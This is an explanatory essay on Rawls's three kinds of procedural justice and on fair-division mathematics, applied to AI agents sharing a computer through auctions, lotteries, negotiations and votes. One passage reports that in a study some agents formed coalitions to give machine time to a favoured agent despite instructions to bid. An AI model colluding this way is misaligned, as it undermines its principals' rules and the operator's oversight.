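# Pure, perfect and imperfect procedural justice in auctions, lotteries, negotiations and votes among AI agents

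## What are the three kinds of procedural justice?

Procedural justice is fairness in how a decision is made, as opposed to fairness in who gets what. A procedure, such as a trial, an election or a draw of lots, is any set of rules that turns what the participants do or report into an outcome. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three relations between a procedure and a fair outcome. In perfect procedural justice, there is a standard for a fair outcome that is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is certain to meet it. In imperfect procedural justice, there is also an independent standard, but even the best available procedure only tends to meet it. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and the outcome is fair because a fair procedure led to it. Rawls was writing about the institutions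 of a whole society, but the distinction applies equally well to a single small decision.

An AI agent is an AI system, usually one built on a large language model, that acts over several steps towards a goal. Two such agents might need the same hour on the same computer, one to test software for a small company and the other to run an analysis for a university lab. The company and the lab are their principals, the people or organisations for whom the agents act. The computer's operator could toss a coin, give the hour to the higher bidder, let the two agents negotiate, or ask the other agents on the machine to vote. If the lab's agent gets the hour, what would make that outcome fair?

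*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) put coding agents in nearly this position. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation by its own deadline, and all of them shared one machine. An agent could run the program, compile code or test anything only during its turn on the machine. Bids, bargaining and votes all fed into the decision about who got which turn. In each round of negotiation, the agents declared what place in the queue they wanted, for how long, and how many credits they would pay. They gave their reasons, could message one another privately, and then voted on the order. A scheduler used the result to assign machine time.

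In those runs, one agent insisted that first place followed from its bid of 650 and that the price settled the matter. Another had the higher bid but gave up first place, citing a principle of deadline safety. The second agent was appealing to what philosophers call an independent criterion, a standard for a fair or correct outcome that can be stated without mentioning the procedure. Which agent is most at risk of missing its deadline is a fact about the agents' work and would be the same without an auction, whereas the highest bid is a fact about the auction itself.

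### The cake, the trial and the bets

Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with several people sharing a cake, where the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the piece left after the others have picked. The cutter can expect to get the smallest piece, so a self-interested cutter makes that piece as large as possible. With n people, the smallest piece is largest when every piece is 1/n of the cake, so the cutter cuts equally. This assumes that the cutter can cut accurately, wants more cake rather than less, and agrees with the others about what makes a piece big. The problem is much harder when agents have different tastes. Rawls thought that perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

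A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The correct outcome is to convict the defendant if they committed the offence and acquit them otherwise, and one can state that standard without mentioning courts. But nobody knows how to write rules of evidence that always produce the correct outcome, so a court may do everything properly and still convict an innocent person.

Some legal theorists would not class the criminal trial as imperfect procedural justice, as Rawls does. David Luban argued in 2010 that the rightness of international criminal tribunals depends on the manifest fairness of their procedures, and he cited the three acquittals at the first Nuremberg trial as proof that it was no show trial. Poama (2012), in *The Globalization of What?*, defends Rawls's classification. Poama replies that legal procedures differ widely but share the purpose of finding out the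 truth about the case, and that a verdict is justified because it punishes the guilty and not the innocent. This seems right about verdicts, since an innocent prisoner has a complaint even if the hearing was flawless. Luban's argument is stronger as an explanation of why a tribunal deserves the trust of people who cannot check its verdicts.

Rawls uses gambling as his example of pure procedural justice. If people voluntarily make a series of bets at even odds and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. Nobody could have worked out beforehand how much each person ought to end up with.

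### Two questions

Some notation makes the differences exact. Let F be the set of fair outcomes, fixed in advance and without reference to any procedure. For the cake, F contains only equal divisions. For the trial, F contains "convict" if the defendant did it and "acquit" if not, so F depends on a fact that the court has to discover. For any procedure P, let R(P) be the set of outcomes that a properly conducted run of P can produce.

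- Perfect procedural justice: F exists, and at least one feasible procedure P has R(P) ⊆ F, whatever the facts of the case turn out to be.
- Imperfect procedural justice: F exists, but no feasible procedure has R(P) ⊆ F in every case.
- Pure procedural justice: F does not exist. An outcome is fair if a properly conducted run of a fair procedure actually ended in it.

The kind of procedural justice in a given case depends on whether there is an independent criterion for a just outcome and, if there is, whether any feasible procedure is sure to meet it. The entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* groups the perfect and imperfect kinds together as "impure". Both have an independent criterion, so their procedures are judged by the outcomes they produce, whereas in the pure kind an outcome is just because of the procedure that produced it. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026),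 in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, take the pure kind as their inspiration when they define fairness among agents as an equal share of influence over a joint decision.

In the pure case, F should not contain every possible outcome. Almost any distribution of the gamblers' cash could result from fair bets, including one in which a single player has everything. If F contained them all, a player who stole the pot could argue that the same distribution might have come about through luck. Rawls blocks this argument by requiring that somebody actually carry out the procedure, so the fairness of an outcome depends on its history.

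The computing hour can be an example of any of the three kinds, depending on the details. Suppose both principals accept that the hour should go to the agent with the nearer deadline, and the operator can read both deadlines from a reliable record. Then F exists and checking the record is sure to reach it, so this is perfect procedural justice. If there is no record and each agent's deadline is private, as Kumar and colleagues arranged by instruction, F is the same, but an agent that wants the hour can misstate its deadline, and a vote of bystanders is not sure to catch the lie. This is imperfect procedural justice, unless someone finds a way to make honesty serve the agents' interests. If the deadlines are identical and neither principal has a better claim, there is no F and a coin toss can make the result fair, so this is pure procedural justice. In the first two cases, a coin toss would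 give the hour to the wrong agent half the time.

The last step, that neither has a better claim, depends on a moral judgement that a utilitarian would reject. Rawls notes that utilitarians always have an independent standard, at least in principle, because they hold that the best distribution is the one with the greatest net balance of satisfaction. They therefore regard social institutions as more or less imperfect means of reaching that distribution. A utilitarian would ask whether the hour does more good at the lab or at the company, and would see tossing a coin as a way to avoid answering that question. So two people can agree on every fact about a procedure and still disagree about which kind of procedural justice it is.

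An independent criterion of fairness can exclude some outcomes without choosing among the rest. When a fair procedure then settles which of the remaining outcomes is the fair one, Rawls calls this quasi-pure procedural justice. He observes that his principles of justice often rule out some laws but permit several others, and he holds that a permitted law is just provided the legislature actually enacted it in the ways a just constitution authorises. An operator does the same on a small scale if it excludes any agent whose principal has no right to use the machine and draws lots among the others.

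### Two confusions

The meaning of "imperfect" has changed since 1971. Rawls used it to describe a problem for which no feasible procedure is sure to give the correct outcome. Later writers mostly apply it to a procedure, and mean that the procedure can err. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice*, for example, procedural justice is imperfect when following the procedure is likely, but not certain, to give the just result. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, express the idea in probabilities. Their perfect court convicts a guilty defendant with probability 1 and an innocent one with probability 0. In one example, a court convicts three quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent, which comes to 1,875 of 2,500 guilty defendants and 750 of 7,500 innocent ones. They even count a court that decides by coin toss as imperfectly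 just, although its verdicts have no connection with guilt. It is hard to see how that court would meet the encyclopedia's requirement that the just result be likely.

Rawls's usage and the later one differ when a sure procedure exists but people use a worse one. Suppose the guests let whoever cuts the cake also choose first, and the shares come out unequal. In the later sense, the guests have used an imperfect procedure. In Rawls's sense, the problem is still one of perfect procedural justice, because a sure method was available. The difference affects what a loser can complain about. A guest with a thin slice can object that the unfairness was avoidable, an objection often unavailable to someone wrongly convicted by a careful court. From here on, "imperfect procedural justice" keeps Rawls's meaning, and "fallible" describes any procedure that can err, whether or not a sure one could replace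 it.

The other common confusion is to cite the cake as an example of *pure* procedural justice. OpenStax's *A Theory of Justice*, a section of its current online textbook *Business Ethics*, introduces the cake as Rawls's example of "pure procedural justice". The same paragraph ends by explaining that what matters is an independent standard of what is just and a procedure for implementing it. That describes the cake correctly, but a case with an independent standard is not pure. Equal shares are the fair division whether or not anyone cuts and chooses, though the procedure is so elegant that it can seem to be what makes the result fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clear pure case, a coin toss to decide which team starts a game. Neither team has any claim to go first, so either result is fair.

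### Before, during and after a run

Background conditions are what must hold before a procedure starts for it to be fair. The participants must know what they are entering and consent to it, and none of them should start from an intolerable position. AI agents may not know what they are entering. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares designed mechanisms with free negotiation in an experiment where language-model agents act as proxies in a matching market, which pairs participants according to their preferences. The study firmly favors designed mechanisms, but one of its limitations is that the descriptions of the mechanisms may have been too complex for the agents to reason about. An agent that cannot reason about a mechanism enters its principal into a procedure the agent does not understand.

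Authority is also a background condition. Poama cites the philosopher Antony Duff's example of neighbours who take it upon themselves to call a local adulterer to account. Even if their hearing were scrupulously fair, the adultery would still be none of their business. Likewise, a vote of the other agents can settle who gets the computing hour only if someone with authority over the machine has left the decision to them.

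Compliance means that the participants and the operator followed the rules. Checking the logs for compliance requires first establishing what the rules were. Kumar and colleagues told their agents to use bids as the primary measure but let them fill in their own ballots. Some agents formed coalitions and gave the slot to a favoured agent when its rivals had similar requests and conditions. Whether those agents cheated depends on whether the instruction about bids was a rule or advice.

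The last two terms, ex ante and ex post, describe when we judge the result. Judging a procedure ex ante means looking at the chances before the outcome is drawn, while judging it ex post means looking at the outcome. If a coin toss decides which of two agents gets the computing hour, they are equal ex ante because each has a half chance, but unequal ex post because one gets the whole hour and the other gets nothing. This inequality is no objection if neither agent has a better claim. A court that decided verdicts by coin toss would also treat all innocent defendants equally ex ante, as Cangiotti and Loi point out, since each would have the same chance of acquittal, but on average it would convict half of them.

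## When can a procedure by itself make an outcome fair?

The argument that a procedure has made its own outcome fair needs four premises:

1. No independent criterion picks out a particular outcome as the fair one.
2. The procedure is fair.
3. The background conditions held when the procedure began.
4. The participants actually carried out the procedure and kept to its rules.

If all four are true, the argument goes, the outcome is fair, whatever it is.

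Rawls's conditions for gambling (fair odds, free entry on fair terms, no cheating) match these premises quite closely. Removing each condition in turn shows why the argument depends on it.

Fair odds are what make the betting procedure itself fair. Butt (2012), in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*, gives the statistical definition. If a bet costs w, and pays x₁ with probability p and x₂ otherwise, it is fair when

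w = p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂

A $10 bet that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails is fair by this definition, and so is a $10 bet that pays $100 one time in ten. Roulette is not fair, because on a wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and a green zero, $10 on red pays back 18/37 × $20 on average, or about $9.73. The odds favour the house even if customers enter freely and the wheel is unbiased.

Background conditions matter because, in a series of fair bets, each player's expected final holding equals their starting one. If one player has $900 and another has $100, and they toss a fair coin for $100 at a time until one has everything, the richer player wins the whole $1,000 with probability 9/10. If that player had stolen $400 from the other beforehand, the two would otherwise have started with $500 each and had even chances, and the fair tosses do not correct for the theft.

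Cheating makes the argument's fourth premise false. If a player palms a card, the rules and stakes may be fair, but the players did not play the game those rules describe.

The premise that no independent criterion applies is the easiest to overlook, because a procedure can run perfectly even when that premise is false. For example, an official could toss a fair coin to decide which of two runners won a race, but if a photograph shows who crossed the line first, the toss has no bearing on who won.

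### Why the procedure has to take place

A thief cannot defend a stolen pot by saying that fair bets might have led to the same distribution. Another reason why a fair procedure must actually be carried out is that it gives the loser a chance of winning. Malcai and Levine-Schnur (2013), in *Which Came First, the Procedure or the Substance?*, use the example of a tennis umpire who tosses a coin to decide whether Serena Williams or Maria Sharapova serves first. Suppose the umpire forgets the coin, tells Williams to serve, and explains that a toss might have had the same result. The toss should have given Sharapova a 50% chance of serving first as well as deciding who serves, so skipping it denies her that chance even if Williams would have won.

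### The direction of justification

Malcai and Levine-Schnur ask whether the procedure justifies the outcome or the outcome justifies the procedure. Guests who let one person cut the cake and choose last can defend the method by pointing to the equal shares it leads to. But the umpire can defend letting Williams serve first only by pointing out that she won a fair toss, because nothing else about her makes her the right person to serve first.

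The distinction has a practical use in law. A court that hears a dispute with links to another country applies its own rules of procedure but may have to apply the other country's substantive law, so it must decide which rules are procedural and which are substantive. Malcai and Levine-Schnur propose that courts treat a rule that looks procedural as substantive if a particular outcome justifies it. They concede that legal rules are less clear-cut than cutting a cake or tossing a coin, because people usually defend legal rules on the grounds of both the procedure itself and its outcome.

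A sceptic might doubt that a procedure can ever make an outcome fair. Perhaps we call a coin fair only because each side tends to win about half the time. *Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004) considers and rejects a general view of this sort, on which only outcomes count and a procedure is just to the extent that it is accurate. If that view were right, every procedure we call fair would owe its fairness to a pattern of results we like, and pure procedural justice would be an illusion.

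One reply is that a fair coin gives the players equal chances before it lands. A coin with a 70% chance of landing heads is unfair to the player who has tails, and we can say so without any opinion about who ought to serve. The long-run record is evidence of the bias, but a fair coin can also land heads ten times in a row. This reply concedes to the sceptic that equal chances are an independent standard. But that standard applies to the procedure, and the argument for pure procedural justice only requires that there be no independent standard for the outcome.

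Another reply appeals to consent. In Poama's account of the gamblers, the results are just because every participant freely agreed to the betting procedure beforehand. That explains why a loser has no grounds for complaint, but people also consent to roulette, where the odds favor the house, so consent cannot be what makes the odds fair. The reply is harder to defend in negotiation, where the parties' acceptance may be the only reason to consider the result fair.

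The most convincing reply is that a procedure can be accurate only if there is a correct outcome for it to reach. If neither player has a prior claim to the first serve, the toss has no correct outcome to approximate, and a theory on which only accuracy matters cannot settle who should serve. The sceptic's argument is strong for trials, where there is a fact to get right, but extending it to the toss would require identifying such a fact.

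### Income, and a just background

Rawls introduced pure procedural justice to apply it to the shares of income and wealth in a society. People choose what to do based on what the public rules say they will be paid, and what they do then determines what they are owed. Meshelski's *Procedural Justice and Affirmative Action* gives the example of someone who becomes a doctor because doctors earn more than janitors. The doctor made that choice under the rules and is therefore entitled to the pay, so anyone who objects to it should object to the rules that created the expectation. Rawls adds that this approach has a practical advantage, since nobody has to keep track of everyone's changing circumstances or show that each transaction is just in isolation.

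Rawls contrasts this with what he calls allocative justice, where someone divides a given stock of goods among particular people with known desires and needs. These people did not produce the goods together and have no prior claims on them. In such cases he thinks it natural to divide the goods according to desires and needs, or even to aim for the greatest total satisfaction. His reasons for leaving income to a procedure therefore don't apply to a computing hour that two AI agents both want, since the hour is a given stock that neither agent helped to produce. The case for tossing a coin for the hour has to rest on there being no relevant difference between the two agents' needs.

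Even for income, Rawls first requires a just basic structure, meaning a just constitution and just economic and social institutions. These include fair equality of opportunity, under which people with similar talents have similar prospects. Meshelski points out that this requirement was unusual. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Rawls cites as though they agreed, had separated procedural fairness from background fairness. For Barry, procedural fairness meant observing the formalities, such as giving no runner a head start. Background fairness concerned the advantages people bring to the race, and a contest between a child and a professional athlete would lack it. Rawls instead held that a procedure confers no fairness unless the background is fair.

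For Rawls, a fair start is not enough. Oba's *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality* divides his scheme into three parts: rules for individual transactions, institutions such as public education that keep the background fair, and periodic adjustments. The adjustments are necessary because many transactions, each fair, can add up to an unfair background for the next generation. Rawls's example is the draft in professional sports, where teams recruit new players in reverse order of the previous season's ranking so that winning teams do not grow ever stronger. Oba stresses that the adjustments aim to keep the institutions working fairly, not to produce a particular pattern of wealth.

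Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known alternative. On Nozick's historical theory, a holding is just if people acquired it justly and then passed it on by just transfers. Rawls calls this a "historical process view" and his own a "social process view", and accepts that both are versions of pure procedural justice. Oba explains the difference with the sports league. On a historical view, any gap that opens up between the teams is acceptable if the league started fairly and the matches were free of violence and cheating.

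The two philosophers disagree mainly about the third premise. Nozick thinks a just start and just transfers are nearly enough to make an outcome just, while Rawls wants the background to stay fair for as long as the process runs. The players with $900 and $100 illustrate Rawls's worry, because each toss is fair but their children start from wherever the tosses left their parents. A defender of Nozick can answer that the players chose to bet, and that a state that keeps correcting the results overrides their choices.

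That answer works only for holdings with no injustice in their history, and few real holdings meet that condition. Nozick therefore needs a principle of rectification for past injustice. The paper *Procedural Versus Substantive Justice* argues that this principle undermines his libertarianism. Nozick himself suggests that in practice it might justify something like Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites Nozick to defend the present distribution of wealth, but a less serious one for his account of what a just distribution would be.

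### The original position

Rawls also uses pure procedural justice to choose the principles of justice themselves. He imagines an "original position" in which people agree on basic principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Since nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage, the situation is fair, and he concludes that the agreements reached in it are fair too. He wants the agreement to determine which principles are just, rather than be a way of discovering what a prior standard had already settled.

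But Rawls also says that he wants to define the original position so as to "get the desired solution". Taken literally, this means that the result justifies the procedure. *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) presents this as a dilemma in which social-contract theories are either purely procedural but not just, or just but only derivatively procedural. Rawls's remark is less damaging in context. He is explaining why the parties must not know particular facts about themselves, because the strong could use that knowledge to get better terms through threats. One can object to such threats without knowing which principles they would produce.

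The original position also fits awkwardly with Rawls's requirement that a pure procedure must actually take place, because it is hypothetical and nobody has ever been in it. Rawls replies that anyone can enter it at any time by reasoning under its restrictions, and that everyone who does so will reach the same principles, because the veil removes whatever would make them disagree. This does differ from imagining a coin toss, which tells us nothing about how the coin would land. But a procedure with only one possible result looks more like a proof than a bet. We would trust the result because the reasoning is sound, and it would hardly matter whether anybody had gone through it.

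### Fair, or only legitimate?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen holds that even a perfectly fair bet does not make its result fair. In the example, as Butt sets it out, two people who are alike in every respect relevant to justice have $100,000 each. Each stakes half of it on a coin toss, so one ends up with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. Cohen calls this result legitimate, meaning roughly that nobody has a just grievance against it, but he does not think it is fair. He compares it to a group whose members start with equal shares and all vote to give half of what they own to two members. The losers agreed, so they cannot complain, but the new shares are unfair by the same standard that made the equal shares fair.

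Cohen is in effect rejecting the first premise. He thinks equal shares were the fair division before the toss and still are after it. This view is plausible for cash, which the two could have kept in equal amounts, and Rawls himself says only that the gamblers' result is fair "or at least not unfair". It is much less plausible for the first serve at tennis, which can't be divided into equal shares. For a computing hour, it depends on whether half an hour is useful to both agents. If it is, an egalitarian can object to tossing a coin for the whole hour.

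Butt accepts, for the sake of argument, that Cohen is right about these two gamblers, but denies that the same is true of all gambles. He proposes that an inequality is fair only if it results from a morally relevant difference between people, though it need not be proportional to that difference. If one person gambles and an equally rich neighbour declines, someone who regards their choices as a relevant difference can call the resulting inequality fair. Cohen's gamblers made the same choice and differ only in their luck. Butt's principle can therefore justify the results of some gambles, but not those of a fair bet between equals, which is the case that best fits Rawls's description.

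William Nelson's "The Very Idea of Pure Procedural Justice" (1980) contains a related objection. As Meshelski reports it, Nelson held that we can understand pure procedural justice entirely in terms of entitlement. The winner of a bet has a right to the money, and on this account there is no further fact about the result being fair. People can be entitled to things without any fair procedure. If an uncle leaves his whole estate to one nephew on a whim, the nephew still owns it.

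Entitlement cannot be the whole explanation, though. If the rules of tennis gave the first serve to the player whose surname came first in the alphabet, Sharapova would be entitled to it in every match against Williams. A coin toss also entitles its winner to serve, but it is fairer, so the difference in fairness must come from how the two rules treat the players.

Nelson also disputed Rawls's claim that his theory uses pure procedural justice from the beginning. This objection fits with his other one, because people are usually entitled to things under some set of rules, and in the original position nobody has chosen any rules yet. Meshelski disagrees with Nelson on both points. She thinks Rawls is consistent because he tests ideas about fair procedures and ideas about fair results against each other until they fit, a method he calls reflective equilibrium. That is a sensible way to do moral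 philosophy, but it means that judgements about results count from the start.

### A permitted range

Meshelski goes further and argues that a bad result always counts against a pure procedure. She holds that harmful results make the game that led to them unjust, while many readers suppose that a fair game makes any result acceptable. Russian roulette is perhaps a good example, since it can kill a player even when everyone enters freely, the odds are equal and nobody cheats.

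She is right that we condemn Russian roulette because of its outcomes. But we can state the objection to a death without mentioning the game, so it seems simpler to say that an independent criterion applies. That criterion rules out some outcomes, and the procedure can settle only which of the others is just. This is quasi-pure procedural justice. Rawls allows for such a limit when he first proposes to treat income shares procedurally, saying that the outcome is just whatever it is, "at least so long as it is within a certain range".

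In legislation, the range is often wide because people cannot be sure which laws satisfy the principles of justice. Violations of basic liberties are usually obvious, but whether a tax reform does the most for the least advantaged depends on disputed economics. Often people can say only that a law is not clearly unjust. Rawls does not consider this indeterminacy a defect in his theory.

Lawmaking combines imperfect and pure procedural justice. Rawls classes it as imperfect because no political rules can guarantee that a legislature will never pass a law that violates the principles of justice. Among the laws those principles permit, the vote works like a pure procedure. A citizen can therefore object that a correctly enacted law violates basic liberties, but cannot call a permitted law unfair merely because they preferred another.

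A protected minimum works the same way. Suppose four AI agents share a machine for 24 hours, and all four principals have an equal claim to at least three hours, because anything less would be useless. Nobody has a special claim to the rest. Any allotment that adds up to 24 hours and gives every agent at least three is permitted. The operator sets aside three hours for each agent and then draws lots for the other twelve, in four blocks of three hours. If the draw produces 12, 6, 3 and 3, that allotment is fair. An allotment of 3, 6, 12 and 3 would have been just as fair if the lots had fallen that way, but the operator may not substitute it after the draw.

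Because the operator sets the minimum aside before the draw, every possible draw respects it, so this is perfect procedural justice as far as the minimum is concerned. Auctioning all 24 hours would not guarantee the minimum. If one agent bought 20 of them, at most one of the other three could reach its minimum, however honest the bidding was. Neither procedure helps decide how large the minimum should be. If the principals disagree about the three hours, they have to argue about what each of them is owed.

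## Can a procedure guarantee a fair outcome?

If any three hours will do, an operator can guarantee four agents three hours each just by counting. But agents often care which hours they get. One may need the machine overnight and another during the working day, so two blocks of equal length can be worth very different amounts to the same agent. The mathematics of fair division deals with such cases. Mathematicians call the thing to be shared a cake. It can be land, broadcast time or anything else that people can divide at any point and whose parts they value differently.

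When agents' tastes differ, "equal shares" needs a new definition. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) uses the two standard definitions. Let vᵢ(X) be the value agent i puts on a piece X, with the whole cake worth 1 to every agent, and let Xᵢ be the share agent i receives.

- An allocation is proportional if vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ 1/n for each of the n agents. Every agent gets at least 1/n of the total by its own valuation.
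- An allocation is envy-free if vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) for all i and j. No agent prefers another's share to its own.

If values are additive, meaning that a piece is worth the sum of its parts, and the agents receive the whole cake, then an envy-free allocation is also proportional. Each agent values the n shares at 1 in total, so its favorite is worth at least 1/n to it, and an agent without envy holds a share it likes best. With three or more agents, a proportional allocation can still leave envy. An agent that values three shares at 0.4, 0.6 and 0 and holds the first has more than a third of the total value, but it envies the agent holding the second.

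### Cut-and-choose with different tastes

For two agents, cut-and-choose guarantees both properties. The cutter divides the cake into two pieces that it values equally, the chooser takes the piece it prefers, and the cutter gets the other. Both pieces are worth 1/2 to the cutter, so it gets exactly half and does not envy the chooser. The chooser's values for the two pieces sum to 1, so its preferred piece is worth at least 1/2.

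Each part of this proof holds however the other agent behaves. The cutter secures half by cutting evenly according to its own values, even if the chooser picks out of spite, and the chooser secures half by taking the piece it prefers, however the cutter cuts. Aziz and Mackenzie note that envy-free procedures in general protect an honest agent from envy even if the others misreport their values.

Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. The cutter values the chocolate at 80 and the vanilla at 20, while the chooser values them at 50 each.

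| How the cutter divides the cake | Cutter gets | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% of the chocolate against the rest | 50 | 68.75 |
| Half of each flavour in each piece | 50 | 50 |
| 99% of the chocolate against the rest | 79.2 | 50.5 |
| The same cut, but the chooser also values the flavours at 80 and 20 | 20.8 | 79.2 |

The cutter values both pieces equally in each of the first two cuts. In the first, one piece has 62.5% of the chocolate, worth 0.625 × 80 = 50 to the cutter, and the other piece is also worth 50. The chooser takes the second piece, which has all the vanilla. A cutter that knew the chooser's values might make the third cut. The chooser still prefers the piece with the vanilla, by 50.5 to 49.5, and the cutter keeps nearly all the chocolate.

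The guarantee holds in all three cases, but who gets the surplus above 50 depends on what the cutter knows about the chooser. Cut-and-choose is therefore not strategy-proof, which would require that no participant could gain by misreporting what it wants, whatever the others do.

The last row shows that a cutter that is wrong about the chooser's tastes ends up with 20.8 and envies the chooser. The cutter broke no rule, so the rules alone do not ensure an envy-free result. They do ensure that each agent *can* secure half. A cutter that gambles and loses has no complaint against the chooser, but an evaluator who looked only at the final shares would call the result unfair.

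An envy-free division can also waste value. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin (2011), in *The Simpler, the Better*, point out that cut-and-choose does not guarantee efficiency. A division is efficient if no other division would make one participant better off without making another worse off. The division in the second row is inefficient because the one in the first row gives the chooser 18.75 more without leaving the cutter worse off.

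They also discuss equitability, which requires participants to value their own shares equally. Here an equitable division gives the cutter about 76.9% of the chocolate and the chooser the rest of the cake, so each values their own share at about 61.5. Cut-and-choose does not guarantee equitability either. So even with two agents and one cake, whether the procedure guarantees a fair outcome depends on the standard of fairness.

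### More than two agents

Under Rawls's rule for sharing a cake among several people, whoever cuts the cake takes the last piece. This does not guarantee everyone a fair share when tastes differ. Suppose one of three agents cuts the cake into three pieces that it values equally. The second agent takes a piece that the third values at 80, leaving two that the third values at 10 each. The third agent gets a tenth of the cake by its own valuation and could not have prevented this.

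A better procedure can still guarantee proportional shares. With four agents and a cake laid out in a line, each agent marks the point that divides the cake in half by its own values. The operator cuts between the second and third marks. The two agents with the leftmost marks share the left part, which each values at half the cake or more, and the other two share the right part. Cut-and-choose within each part then gives everyone at least a quarter. Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published the general method in 1984, and it needs on the order of n log n questions for n agents. Some agents may still envy others, because the agents on the left have no say in how the other two divide the right part.

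Avoiding envy is harder. John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a procedure for three agents around 1960:

1. Agent A cuts the cake into three pieces that it values equally.
2. B trims its favourite piece until it ties with B's second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. C picks a piece, then B picks and must take the trimmed piece if it is still there. A gets the last piece, which is always a whole one.
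4. Whichever of B and C does not hold the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three parts that it values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks a part first, A picks second, and the agent that cut the trimmings gets the last part.

Nobody is envious after the third step, because C picked first, B got one of its two joint favourites, and A got an untrimmed piece. In the last step, A will not envy the holder of the trimmed piece, however much of the trimmings that agent gets, because the trimmed piece with all its trimmings is only one of the three pieces that A cut at the start.

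A *dominates* the holder, meaning that A would not envy the holder even if the holder got all the remaining cake. Aziz and Mackenzie's procedure for any number of agents repeatedly hands out part of the remaining cake without causing envy, until every agent in one group dominates every agent outside it. That group can then leave with what it has, and the others divide the rest in the same way.

Aziz and Mackenzie's procedure was the first envy-free procedure for any number of agents, n, with a limit on the number of questions that depends only on n. A 1995 procedure by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor always finished, but it could take arbitrarily many questions. Aziz and Mackenzie's limit was a tower of six n's, n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n)))), which is enormous even for three agents, since a tower of just three 3's is about 7.6 trillion. In September 2026, *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) reduced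 the limit to 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. In November, *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) proved a limit on the order of n⁶ log n, with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Rawls's definition of perfect procedural justice requires a *feasible* procedure. A procedure guaranteed to divide a cake among ten agents without envy has existed since 1995, but nobody could promise that it would finish within a practical number of questions. If we take the feasibility requirement seriously, this was a problem of imperfect procedural justice for most of that time. It may still be one in practice, because n⁶ log n questions for ten agents is in the millions, even before any constant factor, and the proof assumes that every answer is exact.

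"Sure" can also mean more than one thing. Mackenzie and Suzuki's *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026) describes a randomized procedure that finishes with probability 1 and returns only envy-free divisions, but no fixed number of questions is enough for every run. For an operator with a deadline, the paper offers a version that stops after a set number of questions. This version never returns an unfair division, but with a small probability chosen in advance, it reports failure instead of returning a division.

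A guarantee also depends on its proof being right. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, reports that two researchers found a five-agent counterexample to part of an early version of Aziz and Mackenzie's procedure, which Aziz and Mackenzie then revised. Psomas knows of no error in the revision, but admits not understanding it. Psomas used language models to develop a protocol whose full description and proof fit in a few pages, then checked the proof line by line. This protocol can need far more questions than Aziz and Mackenzie's, but the extra questions might be worthwhile if the participants want to check for themselves that they are being treated fairly.

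### Shares that must stay whole

A computing job that cannot be paused needs one uninterrupted block of time. When three or more agents must each receive a single interval, an exactly envy-free division always exists, but no procedure limited to a finite number of questions can always find one.

The guarantee is possible again if the agents accept a small amount of envy, ε. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) shows that for up to five agents, a number of questions polynomial in log(1/ε) is enough. For seven or more, the number must grow at least as fast as some power of 1/ε. The case of six is unresolved. Tightening ε from a thousandth to a millionth doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by 1,000.

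When goods are indivisible, an envy-free outcome may not exist. If two agents want the same hour and neither can use part of it, whichever agent goes without will envy the other, so F, in the earlier notation, is empty. Splitting the hour would remove the envy only by giving each agent a half it can't use.

Researchers therefore often use a weaker criterion, envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. An allocation is EF1 if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would eliminate that envy. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) gives a short proof that the round-robin procedure always produces an EF1 allocation when values are additive. In round-robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order, each picking its favourite remaining good. An agent that picks before another has the better choice in every round, so it does not envy the later agent. The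 later agent may envy the earlier one, but if the earlier agent's first good is ignored, the later agent picks first in every round and the envy disappears.

For example, suppose two agents both value three slots on a machine at 60, 30 and 10. The first agent takes the slot worth 60, the second takes the one worth 30, and the first takes the one worth 10. The second agent has 30 and envies the first agent's bundle, worth 70, but removing the best slot from that bundle leaves only 10. The result is EF1, though the second agent has well under half of the total value by its own valuation.

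Round-robin can also stay fair when agents misreport their preferences. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (2023) starts from an earlier result about strategic agents with additive values. If the agents reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own report, the allocation is EF1 by their true values. This guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness, because an agent may have to work out what the others will do.

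A stricter criterion, EFX, requires the envy to disappear whichever good we remove. The allocation above fails because removing the slot worth 10 still leaves the first agent with 60 and the other with 30. It would be EFX to give one agent the best slot and the other agent the remaining two. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives an example with three agents, eight goods and non-additive values in which no allocation is EFX. With additive values, an EFX allocation always exists for three agents, but *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, from October 2026, lists the question as open for four or more. If one always exists, a procedure could find it by trying every allocation, because there are only finitely many. So for four agents with additive values, nobody yet knows whether a procedure could guarantee an EFX allocation, even with unlimited computing time.

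### Changing the standard

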